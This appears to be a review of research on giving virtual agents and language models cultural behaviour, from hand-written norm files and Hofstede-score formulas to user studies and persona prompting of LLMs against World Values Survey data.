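The team describes a training room that represents a local house, with virtual people projected on the walls and sensors that track the trainee's position and gestures. Two hosts in such a room might share a culture, with the second more neurotic than the first. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Both hosts' scores start at 50, and an offence lowers the neurotic host's score by one and a half times as many points as the other's. Hosts are happy at 60 or above, neutral from 35 up to 60, angry from 10 up to 35, and furious below 10. A dinner invitation requires a score of at least 70, and criticism requires a score below 35.

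| What the trainee does | Basic effect | Calm host | Neurotic host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greets the host politely | +15 | 65, happy | 65, happy |
| Accepts tea | +10 | 75, happy | 75, happy |
| Stares at the host's wife | −30 | 45, neutral | 30, angry |
| Offers alcohol | −20 | 25, angry | 0, furious |
| Apologises | +15 | 40, neutral | Has ended the meeting |

After the tea, either host could invite the trainee to dinner. The stare rules this out for both, but only the neurotic host becomes dissatisfied enough to criticise the trainee. The calm host just stops looking happy, so an inattentive trainee might not notice that anything has gone wrong. Because there are only four moods, a large loss can change the host's mood less visibly than a small one. If the calm host were at 36 points, losing 2 would turn him from neutral to angry.

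The thresholds also make the order of events matter, although order would not affect a plain sum. If the trainee had apologised to the neurotic host before offering the alcohol, the score would have risen from 30 to 45 and then fallen to 15. The host would have been angry, but the meeting would have continued. In the order shown in the table, he becomes furious and leaves before the trainee can apologise.

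### Actions that nobody wrote

In the CAB project, Van Lent and colleagues were investigating whether a culture module could select which of an agent's identities matters most in a situation, fill in details about another person's identity, shape attitudes to others, influence goals and select culturally specific actions. Neither the CAB prototype nor the TNO agent does all of this. In the CAB prototype, culture mainly affects attitudes and, through them, cooperation. In the TNO agent, it also affects mood and the choice among written responses.

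Neither design has a step that selects the identity that matters most. A TNO agent can use several sets of norms at once, and their weights can make one host very religious and another hardly religious, but the author sets those weights beforehand. If Farid were built this way, his identity as a policeman would carry the same weight at a family wedding as at the station, unless someone wrote a separate file for weddings.

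Neither agent can invent an action. A real host who wanted to spare the visitor's feelings might accept the bottle with thanks and later give it to a Christian neighbour. If the author wrote only the three responses in the earlier example, the agent has to choose one of them, and adding more norms to its file would not give it a fourth. The visitor in the CAB prototype is similarly limited because he selects his actions from menus. He can apologise for the bottle only if the menu includes an apology, and the apology will improve the captain's score only if someone has given it that effect.

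The TNO agent also deals with only one person at a time, and van den Bosch's team left open how to extend it to several. So it can't handle some ordinary situations, such as when a host would accept a bottle if alone with the visitor but refuse it in front of his brother.

Solomon's team hoped to add culturally specific sequences of actions and ways of speaking to CAB. These would let a captain insist on tea before business, for example, or refuse in a way that suits his culture. An author would still have to write each sequence and decide when the captain should use it.

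## Can a few scores for a whole culture produce its behaviour?

Farid can react only to what an author has listed, and a captain from another country needs another list. An alternative is to give every agent the same general model of how people treat one another and adjust it with a few scores for the whole culture. The author then enters a number for individualism instead of writing out each norm.

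*Culturally Appropriate Behavior in Virtual Agents*, a review by Al-Saleh and Romano (2015), lists seven projects in its summary table. Four use Hofstede's dimensions, two use rules for particular social situations, and one uses both. In one of the four Hofstede projects, from around 2010, Samuel Mascarenhas and his colleagues in Lisbon used two dimensions, individualism and power distance, to change which goals an agent pursues and how it feels about events.

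### Scores that change goals and feelings

An agent of this kind gives each possible goal a utility, a number for how much it wants to achieve the goal, and pursues the one with the highest. The Lisbon group divided utility into the goal's effect on the agent and its effect on the other person. In a fully collectivist culture, the two effects count equally. In a fully individualist one, the effect on the other person counts only to the extent that the agent likes them:

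utility = S + O × [(1 − i) + i × R]

S is the effect on the agent itself, O is the effect on the other person, i is the individualism score divided by 100, and R is the strength of the friendship, from 0 to 1.

The group's main test scene was a dinner party at which one guest has medicine and another is sick. Suppose instead that two guests are sick, and that the owner of the medicine would lose 2 by giving it away. The sicker guest, whom the owner hardly knows, would gain 6. The other is a friend (R = 0.6) who would gain 5.

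| Individualism score | Utility of giving it to the sicker guest | Utility of giving it to the friend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 50 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | −2 | 1 |

At a score of 0, the owner helps whoever needs it more. At 50, the owner puts the friend first, and at 100, the owner would rather keep the medicine than give it to the sicker guest.

Power distance adds another term, p × D, inside the brackets, where p is the power distance score divided by 100 and D ranges from 0 for someone of equal or lower status to 1 for someone of much higher status. If the friend is also an elder with a D of 0.5, and the culture scores 0 on individualism and 100 on power distance, the friend's utility rises from 3 to 5.5. The friend now gets the medicine ahead of the sicker guest.

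The same scores affect emotion. The agent appraises each event for praiseworthiness, meaning how well it fits the culture's standards. A positive value can make the person responsible feel pride and the others feel admiration, while a negative one leads to shame and reproach:

praiseworthiness = (O − A) × (1 − i)

A is the effect on the person who acted and O is the total effect on everyone else. An exception sets the value to zero when an act harms nobody and mainly benefits the person who did it, so eating an apple, for example, produces no shame. Suppose a character refuses to give food to a hungry character, gaining 1 while the other loses 3. With Portugal's individualism score of 27, the refusal has a value of about −2.9. With the American score of 91, the value is about −0.4, so the agent's simulated shame is almost zero.

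The formula goes wrong at the individualist end of the scale. At a score of 100, every act, including theft, has a praiseworthiness of zero. But Hofstede describes individualists as people who care a great deal about individual rights, so they would presumably blame a thief. The formula's only moral standard is putting others before oneself, and at a score of 100 that standard has no effect and no other replaces it.

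At the collectivist end, the problem is that the agents are equally generous to everyone they meet, whereas Hofstede's collectivists are loyal to their own group. The formula has no way to represent an outsider, though it works for a dinner party where all the guests belong to the same culture.

The researchers made two videos of the dinner party, changing only the individualism score, which was 0 in one and 100 in the other. All five characters had the same face and the same unusual outfit, so that viewers would not connect them with a real country. In the collectivist version, the character with the medicine offers it to the sick guest. In the individualist version, he criticises the guest for complaining. The 42 viewers, most of them Portuguese, rated the two groups of characters differently on every statement about individualism and collectivism, and in the intended direction. But when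 asked what caused the difference, 63% of those who had noticed one chose personality and only 30% chose culture.

### Standing, claims and conferrals

The group's next design, the Social Importance Dynamics model, does represent outsiders. In *Modeling Culture in Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Mascarenhas, Degens and colleagues base it on Kemper's theory that how willingly we act in other people's interests depends on the status we give them. Each agent keeps a number, called social importance, for every person it knows. The model leaves out power, the ability to force people to comply, which Kemper's theory also covers.

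**Attribution rules** determine a person's standing. Each rule gives a condition and an amount, and the agent adds up the amounts for the conditions that hold. Belonging to the agent's group raises a person's standing, and being an outsider lowers it. A higher collectivism score for the culture strengthens both effects.

A **claim** is the amount of standing an action presumes. In *Can I ask you a favour?*, Mascarenhas, Prada and colleagues (2013) give asking for directions as an example of a small claim and proposing marriage as a very large one. If someone claims more standing than they have, any agent that witnesses the act considers it inappropriate and lowers that person's standing. The collectivism score raises some claims, including the one made by joining a group's conversation.

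**Conferrals** are acts, such as greeting or helping, that show people how much standing they have. Each has a value and a situation in which people expect it. The agent picks the conferral with the highest value that fits the situation and does not exceed the other person's standing.

These parts enter the BDI loop at different points. The agent applies attribution rules when it updates its beliefs, gets goals from conferrals, and uses claims to discard plans that would require too much of someone.

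Suppose a stranger walks into a bar where two customers are talking. With illustrative numbers, and c for the collectivism score:

stranger's standing = 20 − 0.2 × c

standing needed to join the conversation = 5 + 0.1 × c

A member of the customers' own group gains 0.2 per point instead of losing it.

| | Collectivism 20 | Collectivism 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger's standing | 16 | 4 |
| Group member's standing | 24 | 36 |
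| Standing needed to join | 7 | 13 |
| If the stranger joins | Acceptable | Offensive |
| If the group member joins | Acceptable | Acceptable |

The more collectivist customers are colder to the stranger and warmer to their friend, as Hofstede's description suggests. Their response to the stranger changes at a collectivism score of 50, where he has exactly the 10 points he needs to be accepted. Customers would accept him at 49 but take offence at 51, a difference too small for a survey to detect between two societies.

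Now suppose the stranger wants directions to his hotel, and that asking for them claims 1 point. The customers can tell him to ask someone else (a conferral of 1), explain the route (4) or walk him there (15). At a collectivism of 20, they walk him there. At 80, they explain the route if he asks from a polite distance. But if he first sits down at their table, he exceeds his standing by 9 points. If an offence lowers his standing by a third of the excess, it drops from 4 to 1, and the customers tell him to ask someone else.

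A CAB file can't easily produce this result, because it gives each action a fixed effect regardless of who performs it. An author who wanted friends and strangers to cause different reactions would have to write separate actions for them. In the Lisbon model, whether an act is rude can depend on who does it, and a single rude act affects what people will later do for the offender.

The model can also produce a cultural misunderstanding that nobody scripted. An agent can't see its standing in another person's mind, so it estimates that standing by applying its own rules from the other person's point of view. An agent moved from the culture at 20 to the bar at 80 would estimate its standing at 16 and the requirement at 7, so it would sit down confidently and offend everyone at the table.

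It could not offend them on purpose, though. Mascarenhas and colleagues point out that their agents never claim more standing than they believe they have, although people sometimes do. The agents also have no strategy for gaining standing, so one that badly needs a favour will not try to be charming before asking for it.

The group used the model in Traveller, an intercultural training game that opens in a beach bar much like this one, and later compared how Portuguese and Dutch players judged its characters. The bar scene needed 47 entries, made up of five attribution rules, eight claims and 34 conferrals. Both versions of the scene share these entries, and the individualism or collectivism score adjusts only a few of them, so this is less work than writing two cultures separately. An author still had to write all 47 and decide, for example, that "How are you?" counts as a request for personal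 information.

### Rituals

The Lisbon group also gave its agents rituals. An ordinary BDI plan is a means to a result, so an agent can skip a step if a shorter route achieves the same result. In a ritual, the steps themselves have meaning. The author specifies the roles, each role's symbolic steps, and which steps must come before others.

Two cultures can pursue the same goal in different ways. In a made-up example, the goal is to have all the guests greeted and seated for dinner. In one culture, guests wave to the room and take any chair. In the other, they approach the eldest person in order of rank, bow, and remain standing until the elder sits down. Everyone ends up seated in both cultures, but sitting down before the eldest person does would break a norm only in the second.

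ORIENT, a game for teaching young people about cultural differences, used this work. Its players are space travellers who have to work with the Sprytes, an invented people whose planet is about to be hit by a meteor. The software that controls the Sprytes combines dimension scores with rituals and a table of symbols. The table is an example of D'Andrade's "what-counts-as-what", since it lets the same gesture, such as a wave of the hand, count as a greeting in one culture and an insult in another.

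Viewers recognised differences in rituals as cultural much more readily. In an earlier experiment, the group showed viewers two videos that differed in their rituals, and 67% attributed the difference to culture and 30% to personality. These figures are nearly the reverse of those for the dinner party with different individualism scores. The comparison is rough because the experiments were separate, but it fits Hofstede's view that people notice a culture's practices more readily than its values. If a training game relied on scores alone, players might mistake cultural differences for personality and conclude that foreigners are rude.

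### What the scores cannot supply

The scores don't specify any rituals, so an author has to write each one. Van Lent and colleagues make a more general form of this objection, pointing out that nobody could derive from Hofstede's dimensions the norm that a woman in Muslim cultures should not initiate a handshake with a man.

Al-Saleh and Romano think an author can use the scores to find situations that need attention. They take masculinity to be high in Muslim cultures, so an author might expect the details to matter when a woman greets a man. They also suggest that Hindu cultures, with similar masculinity scores, might share many of those details. The scores are useful for spotting such situations, but copying norms between cultures with similar scores is risky. Japan is one of Hofstede's examples of a highly masculine culture, and Al-Saleh and Romano give the bow as its characteristic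 greeting. An author who applied the rule about who should begin a handshake to Japan would therefore have the wrong gesture.

In the Lisbon model, an author could enter "initiate a handshake" as a claim that grows with the masculinity score. But the author must also specify that the rule applies when a woman greets a man, and the score can't supply that condition. The author has to know the norm already and write it in, so the score only adjusts its strength.

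Even then, a claim would be the wrong kind of rule. Anyone with enough standing can make any claim, so a sufficiently important woman could start the handshake without offence. Rank and friendship do give people more freedom to join a conversation, but a rule about contact between men and women doesn't depend on how important they are.

The same problem arises with Farid's bottle. In Traveller's bar, a player who buys the two customers a drink gains standing with them in both versions of the scene. If Farid were sitting there, the program would reward the player for offending him, and no change to his collectivism score would prevent it. An author would have to add a rule about alcohol, much like the one in the CAB file, to get the right reaction.

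A society's general values don't determine the details of how its members behave. A society with high power distance will probably have some way of showing respect to elders, but the score doesn't show whether people do it by bowing, standing up or taking off their shoes. Al-Saleh and Romano conclude that Hofstede's dimensions can't portray every aspect of a culture, and they note that Hofstede himself also considered symbols and rituals necessary.

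Scores are better suited to behaviour that comes in degrees. They can sensibly be used to set how wide or fast a gesture is, but not which gesture a character makes. Al-Saleh and Romano describe a system by Rehm and colleagues that links five of Hofstede's dimensions to how much a character moves and to the size, speed and force of its gestures.

Someone still has to decide how strongly each cultural score should affect an agent's behaviour. Nouri and Traum built agents to play the Ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. They first used their own intuitions about Hofstede's dimensions to set how much weight an agent gave to its own gain, the other player's gain and uncertainty. The results resembled those of human players for many countries but were quite different for others. They then had a program learn the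 settings from games that people had played in four cultures, instead of guessing them from the scores. The settings learned from a culture worked better against opponents from that culture than settings learned from other cultures.

Those guesses may also reflect the designer's own culture. Degens, Endrass and colleagues ran two experiments on acting out masculinity and femininity through virtual characters. They warn that users may not understand what a designer intended, partly because culture influences both designer and user. For example, a Japanese user might see a Dutch designer's idea of modest behaviour as indifference.

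### What each approach buys

Dimensions are useful mainly because they carry over to cases the author did not consider. To move the beach bar to another country, a developer can change the scores and get new behaviour from the same 47 entries, without writing a new culture file. The model also handles new relationships, because it can calculate the standing of a stranger, a cousin or a boss from the same rules. New actions are harder to handle. The dinner-party formula can rate any action whose effects on people the program can estimate, but in the later model someone must first give the action a value as a claim or conferral.

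Listed norms get particular details right. If an author knows that Farid avoids alcohol, one line is enough to make him object to it, and a trainee can learn from the program exactly what went wrong. But the list covers only what someone thought to include.

The two approaches also fail differently. A CAB captain whose file lacks a rule doesn't react, so a tester may notice the gap. An agent that runs on scores always reacts, even in situations nobody has checked, and a wrong reaction can look as natural as a right one. That may be acceptable to a social scientist who wants to see how strangers fare in more and less collectivist societies, because the overall tendency is what matters, but an officer preparing for a real meeting in Iraq needs to know details such as the handshake.

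A designer can combine scores for the general tendency with listed norms that take priority over them. In the beach bar, the program would check for rules about alcohol before it worked out how much social standing a free drink earns. The scores would still determine how warmly the customers treat a stranger who orders tea.

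## Did the hand-built agents behave appropriately?

Researchers tested several of these agents against three standards. Some checked whether an agent followed its own norm file (conformity to the specification), others asked people from different cultures to judge the agent (acceptance by members), and a few compared agents with records of what people do (fidelity to the population). The agents followed their own files well but did less well on the other two standards. None of the agents described here was tested against all three.

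### Agents checked against their own files

Van den Bosch and colleagues configured one TNO agent as a Westerner and another as an Arab. They presented each with ten events, some respecting its culture's norms and others breaking them. Each agent's socio-cultural satisfaction (SCS) rose after respectful events and fell after offensive ones. The agents' moods fitted their scores, and they chose the responses that their norms favoured. Agents with different personalities reacted differently to the same events, as the team had intended.

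The team described these results in words and gave no scores or effect sizes. Their absence matters less than in a psychology experiment, because the file and the fixed scoring rule determine the result in advance.

A test like this can reveal programming errors, such as a plus sign where the code needs a minus or a threshold that triggers the wrong mood, but it can't reveal errors in the culture file, because the tester relies on that file, or on the beliefs of the people who wrote it, to decide which reaction is correct. Suppose an author wrongly believes that Arab hosts take offence when a guest declines a second cup of tea. The author writes this norm into the file, lists declining tea among the offensive events, and sees the agent take offence as expected. If the author had believed the opposite, the agent would have reacted in the opposite way and still passed. Testing more events wouldn't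 help, because the same person would choose both the events and the correct reactions.

Avoiding this circularity requires evidence from someone other than the file's author. Van den Bosch's team acknowledged the problem. They had written the two cultures to develop the program, and claimed only that they had tried to make the norms and weights look plausible (face validity). They also noted that soldiers would need feedback that was valid for the specific culture, and that only field experiments could establish whether the training worked.

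### Learning the model

Solomon and colleagues tested whether people could learn a culture's norms from the CAB program. Their participants were 37 employees of their own institute, and the culture was Shiri-Stawks, the disguised version of Scots-Irish Appalachia. The team used only text so that faces and accents would not influence the participants' judgement.

Seventeen of the employees used the program. They first practised with Shel, a police captain, following a script that covered every available action and reading his responses. They then met Shir, a doctor from the same culture, and chose the actions they thought would be received best. The 20 controls worked through the same lists of actions on paper, using common sense, without seeing either character's responses. Finally, everyone rated each social action from 1 (bad) to 5 (good) from the Shiri-Stawks point of view.

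| Type of action | Average rating by users | Average rating by controls |
|---|---|---|
| Good, and chosen in the meeting | 4.70 | 4.09 |
| Good, but not chosen | 3.52 | 2.94 |
| Bad, and not chosen | 2.11 | 2.73 |

Participants chose too few bad actions to analyse, so the team compared the ratings of actions that people had not chosen. Users rated the good ones 1.4 points above the bad ones, while controls rated them only 0.2 points higher. If controls couldn't tell good actions from bad, a difference at least as large as theirs would still occur about 8% of the time (p = .08), which is above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance.

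People therefore learned something from the program, but it is hard to tell how much. Users had already seen Shel's reaction to every action in the survey, so they may have remembered individual reactions without understanding the values behind them. New actions would have been a better test. The controls received no information about the culture, so the study doesn't show whether the program teaches better than a page of notes. Even the controls rarely chose a bad action in the meeting, which suggests that common sense may be enough for a visitor to handle much of it.

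The study also did not test whether the model was accurate. An action counted as good if it raised the character's score, so this was another test of conformity, this time of how well the trainees' answers matched the team's own file. If the file had made expensive French wine a welcome gift, users would have learned that instead and done just as well. The invented name kept participants from applying their prejudices, but also from applying what they knew. An employee who had grown up in Appalachia would have had no reason to object that people there don't behave like this.

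### Where the cultural content came from

These tests couldn't detect a bad file, so a file's quality depended on its sources, which were often thin. Solomon's team modelled Shiri-Stawks on one book, James Webb's *Born Fighting: How the Scots-Irish Shaped America* (2004). By the time they published their study, they were working with ethnographers on models of mainland Chinese and Japanese culture.

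At TNO, military contractors could edit the agents' files themselves, for example to make a character resemble local people they had dealt with in Afghanistan. Their memories are evidence from real encounters, but someone who has met Afghans only while working with a foreign army knows how Afghans treat foreign soldiers, and may mistake their wariness for part of their culture. An agent based on such memories could help a soldier prepare for the same kind of meeting, but be quite misleading about how Afghans treat one another.

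Published research does not always include the measurements a program needs. Jan, Herrera and colleagues (2007), in *A Computational Model of Culture-Specific Conversational Behavior*, wanted groups of American, Mexican and Arab characters to differ in how close they stood, where they looked and how much their speech overlapped. Their program needed the outer limits of three zones of personal space, but most studies reported only the average distance between two people. For Americans, the team used the anthropologist Edward Hall's figures, which put the limit for conversation between friends at 1.2 metres. They estimated the Mexican and Arab limits from differences in average distance, which gave 1.0 metre for Mexicans and 0.7 metres for Arabs in the same zone.

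The team had even less evidence for gaze. The literature suggested that people in "contact cultures", who stand closer together, also look at each other more directly, so the team increased gaze at the speaker for both Mexicans and Arabs. One study found more overlapping speech among Spanish speakers than among Americans, but the team found no comparable data for Arabs and gave all three cultures the same setting for overlap. The numbers in the finished file all look equally precise, whether they came from measurements or guesses.

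### What people from different cultures thought

Jan's team then asked 18 Americans, 12 Arabs and 10 Mexicans to watch six silent animations, two for each culture, and rate how realistic each was for their own culture. Arab viewers rated the Arab distances as more realistic than the American or Mexican ones, and the Arab animations as more realistic overall than the American ones (p < .01 for both). The Americans and Mexicans showed no preference for their own versions.

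With so few viewers, the study could easily have missed moderate preferences. The characters were all Afghans in a Central Asian setting, and their clothes distracted some viewers. Some Arab viewers commented that the characters didn't touch each other enough, which the ratings couldn't have revealed. The team's model had no setting for touch.

Results for German and Japanese characters were similarly uneven. In *Investigating culture-related aspects of behavior for virtual characters*, Endrass, André and colleagues based their characters on published research and recorded conversations. Viewers in both countries preferred characters whose choice of topics was typical of the viewers' own culture. For nonverbal behaviour, German viewers preferred their own culture's version for only some features, and Japanese viewers preferred theirs only for posture.

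Mascarenhas and colleagues tested Traveller's beach bar with 37 Dutch and 35 Portuguese players. About half of each group met customers with an individualism score of 0, and the rest met customers with a score of 100. Portugal scores 27, the lowest in Europe, and the Netherlands scores 80. The team therefore predicted that the Portuguese would view the collectivist customers more favourably than the Dutch did, and the individualist customers less favourably.

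As predicted, Portuguese players had a better general impression of the collectivist customers than the other players did (F(1,68) = 6.69, p = .012) and considered these customers' behaviour towards the player more appropriate (F(1,68) = 4.68, p = .034). F compares the difference between groups with the variation within them, so a larger value is stronger evidence of a real difference. The two nationalities did not differ significantly on either question for the individualist customers (F = 1.05, p = .309, and F = 0.98, p = .325).

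The researchers gave two possible explanations for the failed prediction. They had designed the scene around the difficulties of being an outsider, so it gave individualist customers few chances to offend a Portuguese player. Portuguese players may also have taken an immediate invitation to sit down as unexpected friendliness, although the team had expected them to find it intrusive.

The questions may be part of the problem. Players from both countries rated the individualist customers as friendlier, more polite and more likeable. The player is a lost tourist and these customers invite strangers over, so the ratings partly measured how pleasant it was to be their guest. A Portuguese player could enjoy the invitation and still think that nobody at home would have made it. One player commented that most Portuguese people don't invite others into their group "just like that".

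Chance may also have contributed to the successful prediction. The questionnaire had about twenty scales, and the effect of the customers' culture differed significantly between the nationalities on three of them. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result on average. But the players' written answers support the prediction. When asked whether the collectivist customers had behaved appropriately, 72% of the Portuguese players said yes, compared with about half of the Dutch. Several Portuguese players explained that they were strangers in the bar.

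The program also recorded what players did, which gives a small test of whether the model matches real behaviour. In the model, joining strangers is a greater imposition in a collectivist culture, so the team expected more Portuguese players to sit alone and wait for the barman. But most players from both countries approached the strangers first. The researchers suggest that the Portuguese may have been bolder when controlling a character on a screen, or that players thought the barman would never come. The assumption about Portuguese behaviour could also be wrong.

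### When viewers see something else

Degens, Endrass and colleagues (2017), in *‘What I see is not what you get’*, made four short videos in which a student asks a professor to extend a deadline. For a masculine culture in Hofstede's sense, they wrote a student who wants more time to improve her work, and a professor who respects ambition but thinks a family event is a weak excuse. For a feminine culture, they wrote a student who had missed the deadline because of a family event, and a professor who sympathises with her. The masculine characters also spoke more bluntly and made larger, faster gestures.

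Seventy-five people took part, and the team analysed the answers of the 65 who came from Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Thailand. Contrary to the prediction, viewers from countries with high masculinity scores didn't prefer the masculine characters. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the data and found one that matched individualism. The Germans and Dutch rated the ambitious student's behaviour towards the strict professor at 5.3 out of 7, while the Japanese and Thais gave it 4.4. When the student with the family event met the sympathetic professor, the Japanese and Thais gave her 5.2 and the Germans and Dutch 4.3. Japan has a masculinity score of 95 and Thailand 34, but viewers from both countries apparently responded to the mention of family, which has more to do with collectivism.

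Viewers also cared about things the designers had not thought important. People from every country commented that the student should have asked earlier, or that an extension was unfair to her classmates. Nobody mentioned the gestures the designers had carefully chosen.

In a second experiment, the team replaced the family event with a broken computer, hoping to remove the influence of collectivism. Eighty-one people from 31 countries took part, but only six countries had enough participants to analyse. The prediction about masculinity failed again. Four of the five French participants wrote that the sympathetic professor shouldn't have granted the extension, but four of the six Russians and four of the five Egyptians thought he was right to grant it.

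Degens's team recommends testing characters with people from many cultures, even if only a few from each, and including open questions. They also suggest retesting after every change, because replacing one excuse had altered how some viewers judged the whole scene. This is a good way to find misunderstandings, but five people are too few to show what French people in general think. The link with individualism needs a separate test, because the researchers made many comparisons between small groups and found it only after their prediction had failed.

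The failed predictions are still a strong reason to test across cultures. A designer who decides that a scene looks masculine and checks this only against their own reaction is reasoning in a circle, like a programmer who checks an agent against its own file. Testers from the designer's own country don't fully solve this problem, because they may share the designer's assumptions.

### Comparisons with what people did

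The clearest comparison with human behaviour comes from the Ultimatum game, in which one player offers the other a share of a sum of money. Researchers have recorded how people in many countries play it. In *Culture-specific models of negotiation for virtual characters*, Nouri, Georgila and Traum (2014) compared those records with how their first agents, based on Hofstede's dimensions, played the game. The sum was $100.

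| Country | Average offer, people | Average offer, agents | Offers rejected, people | Offers rejected, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | $39.21 | $33.13 | 16.1% | 9.1% |
| Chile | $34.00 | $33.13 | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| Ecuador | $34.50 | $33.13 | 7.5% | 1.0% |
| Germany | $36.70 | $36.88 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| Israel | $41.71 | $21.66 | 17.7% | 25.0% |
| Japan | $44.73 | $32.50 | 19.3% | 1.0% |
| Spain | $26.66 | $28.75 | 29.2% | 25.0% |
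| Sweden | $35.33 | $33.13 | 18.2% | 10.2% |
| United States | $42.25 | $41.88 | 17.2% | 12.0% |

The German and American agents came very close to matching the behaviour of people from those countries, but the Israeli agent offered about half as much as Israelis did. The Japanese agent accepted almost every offer, while Japanese people rejected nearly one in five.

The researchers found these results encouraging, but a program that ignored culture could have come slightly closer to the human offers. The agents' offers differed from the human ones by about $5 on average. A program that offered $37 everywhere, the average of the nine human figures, would have been off by about $4.20. Without Israel and Japan, the cultural agents would have done better, with an average error of $1.90 against $3.70, but a developer who had only Hofstede's scores could not have known to leave those two countries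 out. Four of the nine agents also made exactly the same average offer, including those for Chile and Sweden, which have very different scores.

Nouri and colleagues used a program to learn agents' settings from games played in the United States, Japan, Israel and the former Yugoslavia. They found that these agents matched human play better than agents built to pursue only their own winnings. This test was also partly circular, because the team compared the agents with the same data the program had learned from. The data covered only the first and last rounds, so the team had to estimate what happened in between. The settings weren't always specific to one culture either. The agent trained on American proposers matched Yugoslav proposers more closely than American ones.

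Herrera, Novick and colleagues used six cameras to film 12 groups of four people conversing for *The UTEP-ICT Cross-Cultural Multiparty Multimodal Dialog Corpus* (2010). They wanted to use the recordings to set and test the parameters of the 2007 model of standing distance, gaze and overlapping speech. Four groups spoke Arabic, four American English and four Mexican Spanish. The participants stood and moved freely on a carpet marked with dots a foot apart.

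The groups differed in more than culture. One Arab group was made up of two brothers and two cousins, while one American group had three soldiers and a stranger. If the Arabs stood closer together, family ties could have been the reason. The researchers acknowledge that such relationships make it hard to attribute many of the differences to culture.

The recordings still raised doubts about the research behind the agents, because people's behaviour didn't always match it. *Gaze, Turn-Taking and Proxemics in Multiparty Versus Dyadic Conversation Across Cultures* (Herrera, 2010) compared groups of four with pairs and found, for example, that people stood farther apart in pairs and that not all contact cultures had high levels of gaze. The 2007 model had increased gaze for both Mexicans and Arabs because they belonged to contact cultures, so at least one of those settings was probably too high.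 The viewers' ratings in 2007 didn't reveal this problem, perhaps because the camera position often made it hard to see where the characters were looking.

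## How is a culture assigned to a language model?

The people who built Farid had to write a rule connecting alcohol with religious observance, because their program contained nothing about Islam. A developer today can tell a language model that it is an Iraqi police captain and that a visitor is offering it alcohol, and will probably get a polite refusal. The developer doesn't have to write the rule, because the model's training text included many descriptions of Muslim life. The developer only has to choose a culture that the model has already learned something about.

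*The Culture Within* (2026) gives some evidence of this knowledge. It compares the distances between 43 countries in three models' internal activity with the distances between them in their people's answers to the World Values Survey (WVS). Across 903 pairs of countries, the correlations are .34, .28 and .52, where 1 would be a perfect match. Geographical distance correlates with the survey at .25, so two of the models match the survey clearly better than geography does.

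A model with no assigned culture still gives answers that are closer to some cultures than to others. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed GPT-4o's answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map, 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. To assign a culture, a developer has to move the model away from this default by changing the text it reads or the numbers inside it.

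### Naming a country

The simplest method is cultural prompting, which means telling the model to answer or act as a person from a named country. Tao's team asked five OpenAI models the ten survey questions behind the map, first without naming a country and then telling the models to answer as an average person born and living in each of 107 countries and territories.

Naming the country in the prompt reduced GPT-4o's average distance from the human position from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance fell for 71% of countries. Jordan's fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but Finland's rose from 0.20 to 2.43 and Switzerland's from 0.45 to 2.48.

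Naming a country in the prompt has a similar, uneven effect on newer models. Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the test on five models that anyone can download and again found that cultural prompts helped. They then used a program to search for better prompts, scoring each one by how close the model's answers came to the target country on the map. These prompts beat the handwritten ones in most cases.

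The role the prompt gives the model also matters. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 WVS questions to four newer models. They told the model that the user came from a particular country, told it to answer as a person from there, or asked it to predict such a person's answer. The table shows how much each prompt reduced the gap between the model's default answers and the answers of people in that country.

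| Model | User is from the country | Model plays a person from there | Model predicts the person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | −2% | 6% | 11% |

These percentages look worse than they are because each model gave one answer, while the human answers were spread over several options. Even the best possible answer would leave a gap on any question that divides a country. But much of the movement in the models' answers was also in the wrong direction or went too far. When GPT-5.4 made predictions, its answers shifted by 0.261 on a scale from 0 to 1 but ended up only 0.073 closer to the human ones. The prompts helped most with religion, gender roles and work, and least with trust in institutions and democracy.

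For three of the four models, prediction worked better than role play. This is a problem for developers of agents such as a virtual captain, which have to play a role. A developer could have the model predict what an Iraqi captain would do and then act on the prediction, but predicting survey answers well doesn't guarantee behaving well in a meeting.

### Describing the country's values

A longer prompt can state what people in the country believe. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, built such profiles from WVS data for Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. For each of the ten questions behind the map, they turned the answer option nearest the country's average into a sentence. The Indian profile describes a man called Aarav who is careful in dealing with people, considers God very important and might sign a petition.

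The team tested three small models on everyday dilemmas based on the same ten questions. One dilemma was whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. Naming the country brought the model significantly closer to the human position in only one of the 12 combinations of model and country. The profile did so in only five, even though that prompt more or less contains the answers.

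The profiles also seem to contain a mistake. They describe the Mexican character as "not at all happy" and the Danish one as "not very happy", although most people in both countries tell survey researchers that they are happy. The happiness question runs from 1 (very happy) to 4 (not at all happy), so somebody may have read the scale backwards. Anyone who reads the profiles can spot and correct this error, but it would be much harder to find in a model's weights.

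### Combining several personas

A single persona makes one invented person represent a whole country. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) instead uses four personas for each country, written from World Values Survey (WVS) data: one young, one middle-aged, one older and one representing the country as a whole. Its method, DISCA, runs the model on each question once as each persona and averages the results.

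The main test uses dilemmas about a driverless car that must spare one of two groups. Suppose that the model without a persona favours sparing the young over the old by 1.2 points. As the four personas, it favours the young by 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5. The average is 0.5, so the program still spares the young, but with a probability of about 62% instead of 77%. (These numbers are made up.)

DISCA then searches near the average for a result that no persona strongly opposes, and keeps less of this adjustment if two separate searches disagree. It also pulls each decision towards a running average of its earlier decisions for the same country.

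Dao-Sy and colleagues compared the models' preferences with those of people in 20 countries, using millions of human judgments of such dilemmas. DISCA reduced the distance from human preferences by 10 to 24% on six of seven models, and by 3% on the smallest. On Phi-4, a mid-sized model, the distance fell from .454 to .346. Prompting the same model with a description of the country's values left the distance almost unchanged at .452.

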